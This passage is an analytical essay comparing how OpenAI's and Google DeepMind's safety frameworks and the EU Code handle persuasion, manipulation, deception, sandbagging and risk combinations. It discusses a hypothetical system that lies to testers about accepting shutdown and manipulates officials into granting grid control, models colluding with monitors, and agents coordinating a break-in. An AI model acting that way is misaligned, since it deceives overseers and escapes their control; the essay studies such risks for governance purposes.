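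Several experts whom Goldman and Kahn interviewed objected to the change. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, thought it was a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution argued that the change ignores context, since persuasion may be extremely dangerous to children or to people living under authoritarian governments. Harm to one child is far below OpenAI's threshold, but a popular chatbot could do the same harm thousands of times.

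A safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who asked not to be named, defended the decision. He thought that terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with disinformation, and that persuasion is hard to test before release and vaguer than a risk such as chemical weapons. Terms of service let a company ban customers who misuse its system, but they don't help when a misaligned system persuades people for its own purposes, because no customer has broken a rule.

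The Model Spec does apply to the system's own behaviour. OpenAI reorganised it on 29 October 2026 around five values, including honesty and respect for people's own decisions. But CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not yet fully reflect the spec.

### Why persuasion came back

OpenAI listed "harmful manipulation" among the four risks in its Frontier Governance Framework thirteen months after dropping persuasion. It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, which includes influence operations and election interference. OpenAI probably brought the category back because of the EU Code, since the framework is its public summary of how it follows the Code.

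CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the Code requires developers who sign it to assess four specified risks every time, including harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives damage to democratic processes as an example. Manipulation can therefore matter under the Code even if it causes no deaths or financial losses, whereas OpenAI's definition of severe harm mentions only deaths, injuries and economic damage.

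In April 2025, some members of the European Parliament complained that the draft Code had made tests for disinformation optional after earlier requiring them. The final text, published three months later, included harmful manipulation on the mandatory list.

OpenAI has done less with harmful manipulation than with the other three categories. Each of the others has (or shares) an estimate of severity and probability and a three-tier scale, and OpenAI reviews the tiers when it decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. Harmful manipulation has no tiers to review. OpenAI calls its approach to this category "exploratory" and still believes that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

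The legal framework also sets a much lower bar for harm than the Preparedness Framework. It includes risks that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, so a disaster that killed 200 people would count, though it would fall short of the "thousands" in the Preparedness Framework. But the deaths or losses must come from a single incident. A bombing that followed an AI propaganda campaign would meet this test, while a slow rise in political violence caused by millions of separate conversations might not, even if it killed more people.

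### Google DeepMind's different answer

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework on 22 September 2025, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own. A model reaches the level for this risk if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe harm could reasonably result.

Google DeepMind shares several of the doubts people have raised about manipulation as a risk category. It calls research on the subject "nascent" and the level exploratory. It also expects the harm to develop fairly slowly and thinks society could defend itself, but it uses these two points only to argue against very expensive security for the model, and it keeps manipulation on the list. The two companies may therefore agree about much of the evidence but disagree about how to handle a danger that is slow and hard to measure.

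Google DeepMind has also tried to make the danger of manipulation easier to measure. When Axios asked what the company was doing about it, a representative mentioned new tests with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) describes a study that randomly assigned people to use no AI, an AI without explicit instructions to steer them, or an AI with such instructions. The researchers measured people's attitudes before and afterwards, and also what they did.

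This design measures how well manipulation works separately from how readily a model tries it, whereas the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues measured only how well persuasion works. The distinction helps sort scenarios because a dictator needs a system that can manipulate people when told to, while an alignment failure requires one that does so without being told.

### Manipulation with no human behind it

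Google DeepMind places harmful manipulation under misuse, which it defines as people using a model's abilities to cause harm. Nobody in the grid story uses a model to cause harm, so the story belongs under misalignment in the company's framework, as it would in its research scheme. A test designed for misuse by propagandists might never examine how a system itself tries to persuade a minister.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also separates manipulation from loss of control. It lists manipulation under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions, and uses cross-references to connect them.

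A cross-reference is enough in a review, whose readers can use the same evidence for two purposes, but at a company somebody has to run the test and decide what to do about the result. If one team studies manipulation by customers and another studies systems that escape oversight, each could reasonably assume that the other is testing whether a system will manipulate people to escape oversight.

The grid story fits more easily into OpenAI's legal framework. Its definition of harmful manipulation doesn't require a human culprit, and its definition of loss of control covers a model that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down. The story fits both definitions, but so far only loss of control has tiers that could affect a release.

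### Deception as a danger, a symptom and a source of error

None of the four documents has deception as a main category, though both companies take it into account. In OpenAI's legal framework, it is part of the danger itself. The tiers for loss of control depend partly on how well a model deceives:

| Tier | Ability to deceive |
|---|---|
| 1 | Deceives only in narrow situations, after heavy prompting |
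| 2 | Reliably avoids detection in many kinds of test, including when testers read its written reasoning |
| 3 | So stealthy that monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control |

These tiers get harder to apply as the danger grows. Anyone who prompts a tier 1 model in the right way can expose its deception, but a tier 3 model might pass every test. The developers in the grid story would have given their system a low tier because it told them it would accept being switched off.

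The Preparedness Framework also treats deception, even when it does no damage, as a sign that a model's goals may be unsound. A company can argue that a model is safe because its values are sound, and OpenAI expects such an argument to include evidence that the model hardly ever deceives or schemes.

Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI treats deception as a reason to distrust other results. "Sandbagging" means that a model performs worse in a test than it would in real use. OpenAI responds by either finding a way of testing that overcomes this or assuming the highest ability the model might be hiding. Suppose the threshold for dangerous hacking skill is a score of 60, and a model scores 45 but could be holding back up to 20 points. OpenAI would then have to treat its score as 65 and count the threshold as crossed. The model could also be holding back in biology and AI research, so a single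 tendency to deceive can make every category look safer than it is.

A related entry, "undermining safeguards", covers models that deceive or collude with the systems that monitor them. OpenAI must show that its safeguards would still work with such a model, but only if the model has already reached a high level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or self-improvement. The same condition applies to the special report required for models that can work for long periods without supervision.

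The condition makes sense if deception is dangerous only when combined with one of those three abilities. The grid story is a counterexample. Its system needs to plan, lie and persuade, but it doesn't need to make a pathogen, hack anything or improve itself, because the officials give it control of the grid. Such a system could stay below all three of the framework's thresholds.

Google DeepMind has a separate level for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches it when it understands its circumstances and can get round basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out the model "significantly undermining human control". The company therefore has to act unless it can rule this out. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a team member at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, calls the definition "notably vague" and says it doesn't make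 clear which tests would decide whether a model has reached the level. The review also describes this as arguably the most important of these early-warning levels to get right.

The stealth level is an early-warning level for "significant" harm. Google DeepMind reserves its critical levels for "severe" harm, and harmful manipulation has one. In April 2026 the company merged misalignment with AI research. The critical levels for the combined category measure how far a model speeds up or automates AI development, which the company says could make misalignment severe. The levels for manipulation and misalignment therefore measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which danger is greater or which one the company fears more.

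### A model that passes every test

Google DeepMind considers a model acceptable for release if it doesn't reach any of the levels, because such a model shouldn't have the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. Even if that is true for each danger separately, it may not be true for all of them together.

Suppose there are four categories, and a company must hold a model back if it has more than a 1 per cent chance of causing severe harm in any one of them. Model A has a 0.9 per cent chance in each category. Model B has a 1.2 per cent chance for cyberattacks and 0.1 per cent for each of the other three. If the harms are independent, the chance that model A causes at least one of them is

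1 − 0.991⁴ ≈ 3.6 per cent

Model B's total is at most 1.5 per cent. The company would release A and hold back B, even though A is more than twice as dangerous. But if all of A's harms occurred in the same futures, its total would be only 0.9 per cent and the company would have made the right choice. The four separate results don't show which case is true.

This sum can't be calculated for a real model, because the published thresholds describe abilities instead of probabilities. OpenAI, for example, sets one threshold at the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. Nobody knows how much risk a model just below that threshold poses, or how that risk compares with the risk from a model just below the threshold for hacking.

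Two moderate abilities can also combine in a single scenario. If a system has a 20 per cent chance of fooling its testers and, once it has, a 20 per cent chance of talking officials into handing over the grid, its chance of doing both is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent. If the next version has a 40 per cent chance at each step, the probability rises to 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent. Doubling each ability has quadrupled the danger, yet neither version would cross a 50 per cent threshold for either ability.

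The reverse can happen when one ability counts towards several thresholds. OpenAI's category for long-range autonomy includes manipulating people where a task requires it, and its tiers for loss of control include deception. A model that became much better at misleading people could therefore rise in both, and would also be more worrying under harmful manipulation, but the three warnings would not be independent.

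### Do any of the rules look at combinations?

OpenAI does consider some combinations. The Preparedness Framework warns that a model that is good at hacking and can also work for long periods without direction might get past OpenAI's closed environments and monitoring, which could weaken the company's ability to manage every other risk. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had several of these elements, since agents that were supposed to be isolated coordinated a break-in.

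After the attack, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as one called Sol. This rule depends on a model's general capability, so it also covers combinations of abilities that nobody has listed, though it doesn't estimate how dangerous those combinations are. OpenAI still uses the separate thresholds. In September 2026, its *Path to Astra* placed a model at the highest level for cybersecurity, which alone was enough to require stronger safeguards.

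Google DeepMind calls the ability to do AI research a "cross-cutting risk factor" because it could worsen misuse, misalignment and wider social risks. It gives this ability separate capability levels, which avoids guessing how much of each danger comes from faster research. Persuasion and deception also contribute to several dangers and could be treated the same way, but Google DeepMind puts manipulation under misuse and stealth under misalignment.

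Neither company's rules for accepting a risk combine the categories into a total. The GovAI reviewer suggests that Google DeepMind could explain how it will assess the overall risk from its models, and mentions Anthropic's commitment to publish "Risk Reports" as a step in that direction. CSET says developers repeat the EU process until a model reaches an acceptable level of risk "across all identified risks". If that means each risk must be acceptable by itself, model A passes, but if the risks must be acceptable together, someone has to estimate how much they overlap.
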